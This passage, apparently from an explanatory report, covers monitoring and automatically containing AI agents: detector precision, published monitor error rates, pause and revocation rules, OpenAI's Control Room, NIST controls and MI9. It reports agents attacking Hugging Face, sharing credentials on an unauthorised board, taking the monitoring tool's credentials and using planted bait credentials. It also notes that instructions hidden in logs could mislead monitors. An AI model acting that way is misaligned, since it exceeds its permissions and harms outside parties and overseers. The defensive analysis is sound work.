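If 100 of 1,000,000 runs are harmful, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate raises 90 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which adds 9,999 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. Judging the detector by its detection and false alarm rates without accounting for how rare harmful runs are is called the base-rate fallacy. The table shows the effect of improving each rate.

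| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Catching every harmful run would barely raise the precision, because almost all the alerts come from harmless runs. For about half the alerts to be real, the company has to cut the false alarm rate to roughly the base rate of harmful runs.

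In Axelsson's example, a small office network produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one record in 100,000. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had published false alarm rates at least ten times that. Those results are more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

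Although only 0.9% of its alerts are correct, the detector cuts the number of runs to examine from 1,000,000 to 10,089 and keeps 90 of the 100 harmful ones. That makes it a useful first filter for a slower, more careful program. It is much less useful to a person, who would need about 840 hours to review every alert at five minutes each.

Precision also depends on where the company uses the detector. In July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A detector with the same 90% and 1% rates would have flagged 630 of those 700 and five of the other 500, for a precision of 99%. A security team should therefore take an alert more seriously when it comes from a test that asks agents to break into software than when it comes from an ordinary office task.

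### Measured error rates

Published tests of agent monitors differ widely in what they count as harmful and where their cases come from. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Anthropic's reviewer. The table compares these results with Anthropic's own and with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose system uses rules to choose which actions a model examines.

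| Test | Harmful cases | Missed | Harmless cases | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff use | 52 real actions | 17% | 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, data theft | 1,000 constructed attempts | 5.7% | None | Not measured |
| Stress test in BestHub | 142 actions in constructed scenarios | 81% | 111 actions in constructed scenarios | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, tuned system | 81 runs of constructed tasks | 27% | 68 runs of constructed tasks | 6% |
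| Yang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,505 constructed responses | 15% | 1,505 constructed responses | 36% |

Only one of these tests used harmful actions from real work, and it had the smallest sample, with 52 actions. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test could not include harmful actions that nobody had noticed. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

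In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had approved. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each tool call. If errors were independent, a third of sessions with 100 reviewed calls would include at least one mistaken block. If only one call in 10,000 were an overreaching action, about 2% of the reviewer's blocks would be correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block over several months, but does not report how many of those blocks were correct.

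The stress test had much worse results. It put Claude Code through 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was. Another model judged each of the 253 resulting actions, and people verified its judgements. The figures in BestHub imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewing model, because Claude Code's fixed rules had already let them through. The reviewer also missed 70% of the harmful actions that reached it. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, but they suggest that a reviewer's error rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose.

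Zhang and colleagues took their test runs from a public set of simulated office tasks, in which some of the agent's simulated coworkers press it to do something unsafe. They kept only runs that two separate checks had both labelled clearly safe or clearly unsafe. This gave them reliable labels but made the test easier by removing borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to judge. More than half of the test runs were harmful, so 94% of the system's alerts were correct. If only 100 in a million runs were harmful, about 0.1% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

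They also looked at ten harmful runs that their tuned system missed but full auditing caught. In five, the rules had not selected the action that mattered. Two of those actions were web browser clicks that the record identified only by number, so no rule could depend on what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model was given the relevant action but did not rate it as serious enough to flag the run.

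Agent-Sentry, which uses patterns from past legitimate runs, is closer to pure anomaly detection. Its false alarm rate is 4.9%, so it would wrongly stop about 49,000 of a million mostly harmless runs.

Yang and colleagues' test covers a wider range of misbehaviour, but it uses answers, code and reasoning, which are further from agents' work. The researchers paired each bad response with a good one to the same task. They produced some of the bad responses by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim to be certain of the wrong answer, and keeping the cases where a model that had been right changed its answer. The monitors were mostly inexpensive models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, because for one group of questions the "good" response was just the one people had preferred.

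Much lower false alarm rates seem possible. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories, so it must have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of them at that level, though OpenAI cannot say how much the monitor missed.

### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, a US retail chain, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation.

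The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and installed software on the tills to copy card details. On 30 November, they installed more software to send the stolen data out of the network. A detection system from the security company FireEye reportedly raised an urgent alert then, and again when the attackers updated this software on 2 and 3 December. The attackers began sending data out on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted the company on 12 December. Target removed most of the malicious software three days later.

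If this timeline is right, the staff had about two days between the first alert and the first transfer of data out of the network. A response within a day would have come before the stolen data left, so Schwartau's condition could have held.

Target confirmed only part of the story. A spokeswoman told Dark Reading (*Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*) that the company logged "a vast number of technical events" each week. She said a small amount of the attackers' activity had reached the security team, which decided that it did not need immediate follow-up.

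The more specific claims come from a Bloomberg Businessweek article by Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014), who interviewed more than ten former Target employees and eight people with knowledge of the theft. They reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore received the alert on 30 November and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody reacted. The Senate staff relied on this article for their account of the FireEye alerts.

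Businessweek also reported that, before the attack, Target's security team had disabled a FireEye function that deleted malicious software automatically. Its sources were two people who had audited FireEye's performance after the breach, according to a Reuters story quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014). Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers disabled the function because it was known for mistaking legitimate data for malicious software and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target may have disabled it because of false alarms, but nobody has published its reasons.

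False alarms might also explain why Target's employees did not act. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that employees could have dismissed the alert if the system raised alarms often, and note that the alert had only a generic name, "malware.binary". This is a guess, since the public record does not show how many alerts FireEye's system sent or how many were false. A former Target IT employee told the Star Tribune that the company had probably not fully integrated FireEye's system into its daily security work. A more precise detector would have helped with false alarms but not with incomplete integration.

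### Ways to reduce alert overload

Axelsson thought that if half of an alarm's warnings were false, most operators would stop trusting it and learn to ignore it, even when they had time to investigate each warning. His evidence came from studies of people running power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet done such studies in computer security. He also pointed out that burglars had long known to try to defeat an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

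Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people's attention depends on what they have to judge. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern. Still, an alert that explained what an agent was trying to do might get more attention than a generic warning.

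A better model could reduce both kinds of error, since some of the models Yang and colleagues tested missed less and raised fewer false alarms than others. But changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

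Extra training did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a small model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour. It became much better at recognising insecure code, but it missed 70% of the cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task, up from 49% before the training. This matters particularly for anomaly detection, whose main advantage is supposed to be noticing failures nobody has seen before.

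Giving the reviewer model more information may help more. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving its reviewer model more information about the environment, such as who could read a code repository. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the model caught about half of those it had previously missed, though it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false alarms.

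Narrower rules can bring false alarms close to zero. Each invoice in the subscription company's reminders belongs to one customer, so an alert for any attachment containing more than one customer's account number would almost never be wrong. But that rule would detect only one type of failure. Axelsson noted that the designer of a signature faces the same trade-off, because a more general signature catches more variations of an attack but also flags more harmless behaviour.

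A company can also raise the base rate by monitoring only the runs that are more likely to be harmful. Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal to concentrate monitoring on high-stakes agents would have this effect if those agents also failed more often. If 50 of the 100 harmful runs were among 10,000 high-risk ones, a detector with the same 90% and 1% rates would raise about 145 alerts on those runs, and 31% of them would be real. The company would miss the other 50 harmful runs. Monitoring a random sample would also reduce the number of alerts, but their precision would stay the same.

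Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alert, which is expensive, and ignoring alerts, which makes the detector useless. If the subscription company required two independent warnings about a run, each with the 90% and 1% rates, it would catch 81 of the 100 harmful runs and raise about 100 false alarms, so 45% of its alerts would be real. Two warnings about the same run are seldom independent, because whatever makes a harmless run look suspicious once is likely to do so again. Waiting also gives the agent more time to act, and an agent that transferred money to the wrong account might never trigger a second warning.

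## When an alert should change an agent's permissions automatically

Waiting for a second warning, or for a person to read the first one, gives a harmful run more time to do damage. But software that acts immediately will sometimes restrict an agent that has done nothing wrong. A company can estimate the harm from delays and from mistaken restrictions in advance, and use those estimates to decide which alerts should change an agent's permissions automatically.

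### The decision rule

Suppose p is the probability that an alert is real, C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and S is the loss the company saves by not waiting for a person. Software that acts at once saves S with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average, this is better than waiting when pS > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + S) > C, so the software should act without waiting when:

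p > C / (C + S)

S includes only the harm that would happen during the wait. Suppose an agent is sending 50 customer records a minute to an outside address, an analyst needs 20 minutes to respond, and each leaked record costs the company $20. Then S is 50 × 20 × $20, or $20,000. If the agent has instead just transferred $20,000 to the wrong account and isn't about to make another transfer, S is zero because waiting adds no further loss.

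One response to the leak is to pause the run. If a mistaken pause costs $50 in staff time and late work, the threshold is 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%. Another response is to revoke a credential that several other systems also use, which causes a $30,000 outage and raises the threshold to 30,000 / 50,000, or 60%. The outage also happens when the alert is real, but the calculation leaves out that cost on the assumption that a person would have revoked the credential anyway.

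The detector that raised 10,089 alerts in a million runs, with a precision of 0.9%, meets the first threshold but falls far short of the second. The table shows what would happen if software applied each response to every alert.

| Response | Saved on 90 real alerts | Cost of 9,999 false alarms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | $1.8 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million gained |
| Revoke the shared credential | $1.8 million | $300 million | $298 million lost |

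An automatic pause can be justified even if 99 out of 100 of a detector's alerts are false, though few analysts would keep reading them.

The rule compares one response with waiting, but a company can usually choose among several responses. Suppose a pause would save $19,000 of the $20,000 and revocation would save all of it. Compared with a pause, revocation then saves $1,000 more on a real alert and costs $29,950 more on a false one, so it is better only if p exceeds 29,950 / 30,950, or about 97%. The 60% threshold applies only if a pause is unavailable or would not work.

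Pausing an agent sometimes does not work. If the agent has set up a forwarding rule that automatically copies records, the rule will keep copying them after the agent is paused.

Precision is also an average over all of a detector's alerts, so the company should estimate p separately for each type of alert.

A mistaken pause hurts the company, but much of the harm from leaked payment histories falls on its customers. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate S and wait too often. The rule also uses averages, so it is a poor guide to losses that nobody can price or that the company could not survive.

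Finally, the $50 figure depends on somebody reviewing each pause properly. If 10,089 pauses overwhelm the reviewers and they start resuming runs without reading the alerts, a pause will only postpone the leak.

### A ladder of responses

An alert can trigger many responses between doing nothing and shutting an agent down. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent besides allowing or denying an action: pause the agent, refer the action to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or reverse it. The table arranges seven common responses roughly from least to most disruptive.

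| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How to reverse it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | Storage, and more private data in the log | Stop the extra recording and delete what nobody needs | Any alert |
| Slow down | Late work | Restore the normal speed, though the lost time is gone | A weak sign of harm that grows with each action |
| Require approval | Employees' time and attention | Remove the requirement | A doubtful action that a person can judge |
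| Remove write access | The agent can read but cannot finish tasks that change anything | Return the permission | Repeated anomalies, or one clearly unwanted change |
| Pause | All the agent's work waits | Resume from a saved state | A credible sign that harm is under way |
| Revoke credentials | Everything that uses the credentials fails | Issue and install new ones | Strong evidence of theft or misuse |
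| Stop all similar agents | An outage wherever the company uses them | Check and restart each one | Evidence of a shared fault, or of agents working together |

The order of restrictions depends on the agent's job. Removing write access doesn't disrupt an agent that only reads, while slowing an agent that is repairing a failed system could do more harm than pausing one that sends reminders.

The disruption from revoking a credential depends on how many agents share it. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for its package server, so revoking it would have cut off agents that had done nothing wrong. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs after the server failed.

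*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a system in which each agent had its own signed identity, so software could revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. The researchers also planted a fake credential as bait. An agent doing its job properly should have no reason to use the credential, so using it is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than an unusually large attachment is. In one test, three agents used the fake credential between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The software immediately revoked their access and refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept working. No agent exported any data, but this is little evidence that the defence works, because all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist.

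Even this evidence can be misleading. In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one, and the software revoked its access. If revocation affects only one agent, a mistake may do little more than interrupt that agent's work.

Vendors also argue for stopping one agent at a time. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software that isolates individual agents, compares stopping a whole system of agents to closing a factory because one machine is faulty. He adds that a rogue agent is usually just stuck in a loop that wastes money. Stopping that agent would be enough in such a case, but not in one like July's, when OpenAI's agents were sharing credentials and instructions on a message board.

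Designs also differ in how they escalate restrictions on an agent. *AgentCap* (2026) lowers an agent's trust score after each anomaly. The score starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.7 each time, so three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. If the software had flagged every oversized attachment and treated email as a sensitive permission, the subscription agent would have sent the file to two customers instead of twenty-eight.

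But three long invoices in a row would also shut down a harmless run. Refused requests also count as anomalies, so an agent can lose its permissions by looking for a permitted route after a refusal. Depending on the numbers chosen, *AgentCap* isolated the agent after anywhere from one to ten anomalies across 23 settings.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers that bases the response on severity instead. Software limits the agent's computing power after a minor violation, removes its access to shared files after a moderate one, suspends it after a severe one, and ends the job and revokes its credentials after a critical one. This suits harm that happens in one step, since the software does not have to wait for a second anomaly. However, somebody must have classified the violation correctly beforehand.

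### OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made pausing the activity the default response to its most severe alerts, which include violations of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, on 27 June, staff investigated a real alert and let the run continue.

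The decision rule supports this default. Mistakenly pausing an experiment mostly wastes time, while a real alert may mean that agents are breaking into another company, so C is small compared with S. Staff who are still unsure after half an hour therefore have enough reason to pause the experiment.

The half-hour wait is harder to justify, because an agent leaking 50 records a minute would leak 1,500 in that time. If staff will pause the agent whenever they are unsure, they could pause it first and investigate afterwards. Waiting makes sense only if pauses are disruptive and staff can usually identify false alarms quickly.

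The rule also depends on whether someone answers the page. In its August report, OpenAI described work on software that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short period. An unanswered page lengthens the wait, which increases S and lowers the threshold for acting, even though it does not make the alert more likely to be real.

By November, OpenAI had gone further. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a service that works as follows:

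1. Each research job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends Control Room a request with the job's number.
4. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the software refuses to produce any more output for it.

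The last two steps take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each request afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can issue a stop command on its own.

This shortens the response delay from as much as half an hour to about half a minute. It does not shorten the detection delay, because the 35 seconds begin when the monitor decides to intervene. Cutting off a model's output also may not stop a script the agent has already started. Raj gives no figures for mistaken stops, which outsiders would need to judge whether the monitors are accurate enough to have this power.

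### NIST's controls and MI9

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes several automatic responses. The table compares two of its controls with a design for AI agents from *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays.

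| Control | Trigger | Response | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-4(7) | A suspicious event | Notify named staff and take the least disruptive action that ends the event | The action may be only a request for a person to respond |
| NIST IR-4(5) | A security violation on the organisation's own list | Disable the system automatically | Disabling it may conflict with the need to keep operating |
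| MI9 | Rule violations and unusual behaviour, weighted by the agent's risk | One of four levels of containment | An abrupt stop can cause further failures |

The two NIST controls are near opposite ends of the ladder. SI-4(7) applies to events that only look suspicious. An organisation could follow it by having software alert an analyst to decide what to do, which would leave the agent running. IR-4(5) applies to confirmed, serious problems, such as an attack that has taken information out of the system or a software error that could endanger people.

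NIST has each organisation list the violations and choose the actions, and does not set a probability for either. Another control, SI-4(3), comes closest to an automatic policy change because it connects intrusion detection to access control so that the organisation can isolate an attack quickly. Under IR-4(2), organisations also set time limits for such changes.

NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general. It plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed them only as proposed use cases in October 2026. The title follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage.

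MI9 has four levels between the two NIST controls:

- State-preserving monitoring: the agent keeps working, but software records more and a person checks high-risk decisions.
- Planning intervention: the agent finishes its current task but cannot start new plans or change its goals until somebody reviews it.
- Tool restriction: the agent loses some of its tools or receives read-only versions.
- Execution isolation: the agent continues in a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic answers but have no outside effect.

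For a trading agent in normal market hours, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring it more closely when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricting it when it tries to trade something it isn't permitted to trade, and isolating it when its position exceeds 150% of its limit. Unusual behaviour alone triggers only the mildest response, which makes sense because most anomaly detectors have low precision. But isolating the agent at 150% of its limit is late, since a check before each order could have stopped it at 100%.

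MI9 also restricts an agent more severely for the same violation if the agent is more autonomous. More autonomous agents can do more damage, so S is higher, but they often do more of the company's work, so C may be higher too.

MI9's results are hard to apply to real agents. Gemini models generated the 1,033 scenarios and the logs, then calculated the scores. In these simulations, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts. The paper's very low "false positive rate" is the share of detections that were false (one minus precision). About two-thirds of the scenarios contained an attack, far more than in ordinary work.

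### How automatic responses can cause harm

An automatic response can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. *SecODD* (2026) describes a scenario in which a defensive agent detects software renaming large numbers of files on an important server. This can be a sign of ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes an account. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service because of the agent's response. People at Knight Capital made a similar mistake when they removed working code from seven servers, and an automated system could make that kind of mistake faster.

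*SecODD* recommends that the agent use a milder response when it has no information about planned changes, and find two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything. It also recommends suspending the agent's power to act alone after repeated false alarms on the same type of system.

An attacker could exploit that last safeguard by causing false alarms until the company suspended the automatic response, then beginning the real attack. Switching to a less disruptive automatic response, such as a pause, would be safer than having none.

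An attacker may also want to trigger the automatic response. Someone who can email the subscription company could write a message that leads its agent to do something suspicious. If the software then revoked a shared credential, one email would cause a $30,000 outage. The decision rule doesn't account for this, because it estimates p from past alerts, and deliberate false alerts push p below that estimate. The company can limit the damage by giving each agent its own credentials and by requiring evidence that an outsider can't easily create before the software revokes access.

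Attackers can also target the monitor. Connor Tabarrok, of the AI safety evaluation startup Equistamp, told IT Brew that the way monitors interpret logs can become a vulnerability. An instruction hidden in a log entry might cause a monitoring model to ignore a harmful run or stop a harmless one.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent that has bought an investment but has not yet made the trade that would offset its risk. Ending the run then would leave the bank exposed to a fall in the price. Stopping an agent that supervises other agents could leave a whole trading desk without oversight. MI9's planning intervention avoids this by letting the agent finish its current task, but that would be wrong for the subscription agent, whose current task was to send the remaining emails.

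A company can reduce this problem by identifying safe stopping points in advance. The subscription agent can stop between any two emails if the log shows who has already received one. A trading agent should stop only after completing both halves of a paired trade, unless the software that stops it can make the second trade.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. Control Room fails closed, meaning that all requests for model output are refused when the service is unavailable. The Insider reports that OpenAI applied this policy to frontier research first and planned to extend it to other research within days. The alternative, failing open, lets agents continue without monitoring.

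Whether agents should stop when the monitor fails (failing closed) or keep running (failing open) depends on what an unmonitored hour would cost. With a million runs a month, about 1,370 start each hour. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the detector catches 90% of those, and each catch saves $20,000, the monitor saves about $2,500 an hour on average. Failing closed makes sense if stopping every agent for an hour costs less than that. Failing open is much more dangerous if an agent or an attacker can disable the monitor, because the monitor is then more likely to fail during a harmful run. A company could also let agents continue with read-only access until the monitor returns.

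*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends keeping stop mechanisms, as well as logs, where the agent cannot reach them. OpenAI's agents showed why on 19 July, when they obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

### Trials before the software can act

A company can test an automatic response on past runs before turning it on. It replays the logs, records when the software would have acted, and asks people to judge each case. In the subscription company's 1,000 runs, the detector raised 28 alerts, of which eight were real. If each pause cost $50, the 20 false alarms would have cost $1,000, which the company can compare with the harm that the other eight pauses would have limited.

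Even this small sample can settle some decisions. The detector's precision was 29% in these runs, and the true figure is probably between 15% and 47%. That whole range is far above the 0.25% threshold for a pause and below the 60% threshold for revoking the shared credential. If ten past alerts of a more specific type had all been real, that type's precision would very probably be above 74%, since a less precise type would be right ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. Revocation might then be justified, as long as future alerts resembled past ones.

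A replay cannot show which other systems the restriction would have disrupted. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes testing each containment measure on a simplified model of the company's network, to check for failures that spread between systems. The software must also prepare a script to reverse the measure. In this design, a person must still approve any change to a system's configuration, which would take too long to stop a fast leak. But a company could test its standard responses this way in advance and let software apply the ones that passed automatically.

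The next step is a trial on live runs in which the software records what it would have done but does not act. This shows whether the detector still works after changes to the model or the tools. The company can then let the software use the least disruptive responses on a few agents, and add stronger ones as evidence accumulates.

Testing has to continue after that, because a month without alerts can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitor failed. NIST recommends regularly testing monitoring tools and the organisation's response to incidents, through exercises that range from discussions to full interruptions of a system. *SoK* (2026) also recommends regular drills that record how long it takes to contain an agent. The subscription company could have a test agent email a file of invented customers to an address the company owns, then count how many emails went out before the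 software stopped it.

### Limits on what the software can change

An automatic response should have a limited scope. The company can limit it to the agent that triggered the alert, a short list of permissions, and a fixed period, after which a person must review it. If that agent has created others, the response may need to cover them too. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that has lost a tool could otherwise keep using it through another agent that still has it.

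The company can also cap how often the software may act in an hour. In the example of a million runs a month, the detector raises about 14 alerts an hour. A sudden jump to 200 would mean that either the detector had broken or many agents had failed at once. A cap on revocations would prevent a broken detector from shutting down the company. A cap on pauses makes less sense, because a pause does little harm, and in a real mass failure, like the one involving 700 of OpenAI's agents, the company would need to pause every failing agent.

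Software should be able to tighten an agent's permissions by itself but not to loosen them. Restricting an agent by mistake interrupts some work, which is less harmful than removing protection when somebody has reason to doubt the agent. Progent's policy updates follow the same principle.

Automatic recovery can unintentionally break this principle. In *AgentCap*, each normal action closes 1% of the gap between an agent's trust score and 1. An agent that had lost write access after two anomalies would need at most 33 normal actions to return to the score it had after the first. At one action every ten seconds, that would take at most five and a half minutes. If the software restored write access as soon as the score recovered, a misled agent could do enough harmless work to regain it before an analyst had read the alert.

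### Restoring access

A person should therefore decide when to restore access, although some cases need less scrutiny. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a system in which a user can lift some restrictions by passing a challenge, such as proving their identity. Only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager. Interviewing an agent would be less useful, but the team can read the log and question the employee who instructed the agent.

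The company should name in advance who can restore access. OpenAI plans to define who may pause an activity, who may isolate a system, and who may approve restoration after an incident. Without a named person and a deadline, a pause can turn into a long outage, and employees may give the work to another agent that nobody monitors.

*SoK* recommends preserving the session's state when software revokes an agent's credentials, so that investigators can examine it. The saved state also makes it easier to resume the session after a false alarm. But after a real alarm, the state may still contain the instruction that misled the agent, and the agent could repeat the same action, so a fresh start is safer. An agent that spent time in MI9's simulated environment also needs a fresh start, because its record would include emails it never sent.

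Access can return in stages, in roughly the reverse order of the ladder. The subscription agent might first be able to read records, then prepare emails for an employee to check, and finally send them without approval. Before the agent sends anything, someone should confirm that the search tool no longer saves every customer's history in one file and that the new rule blocks the old attachment in a replay of January's mailing. They should also remove from the list the twelve customers who have already received a correct reminder.
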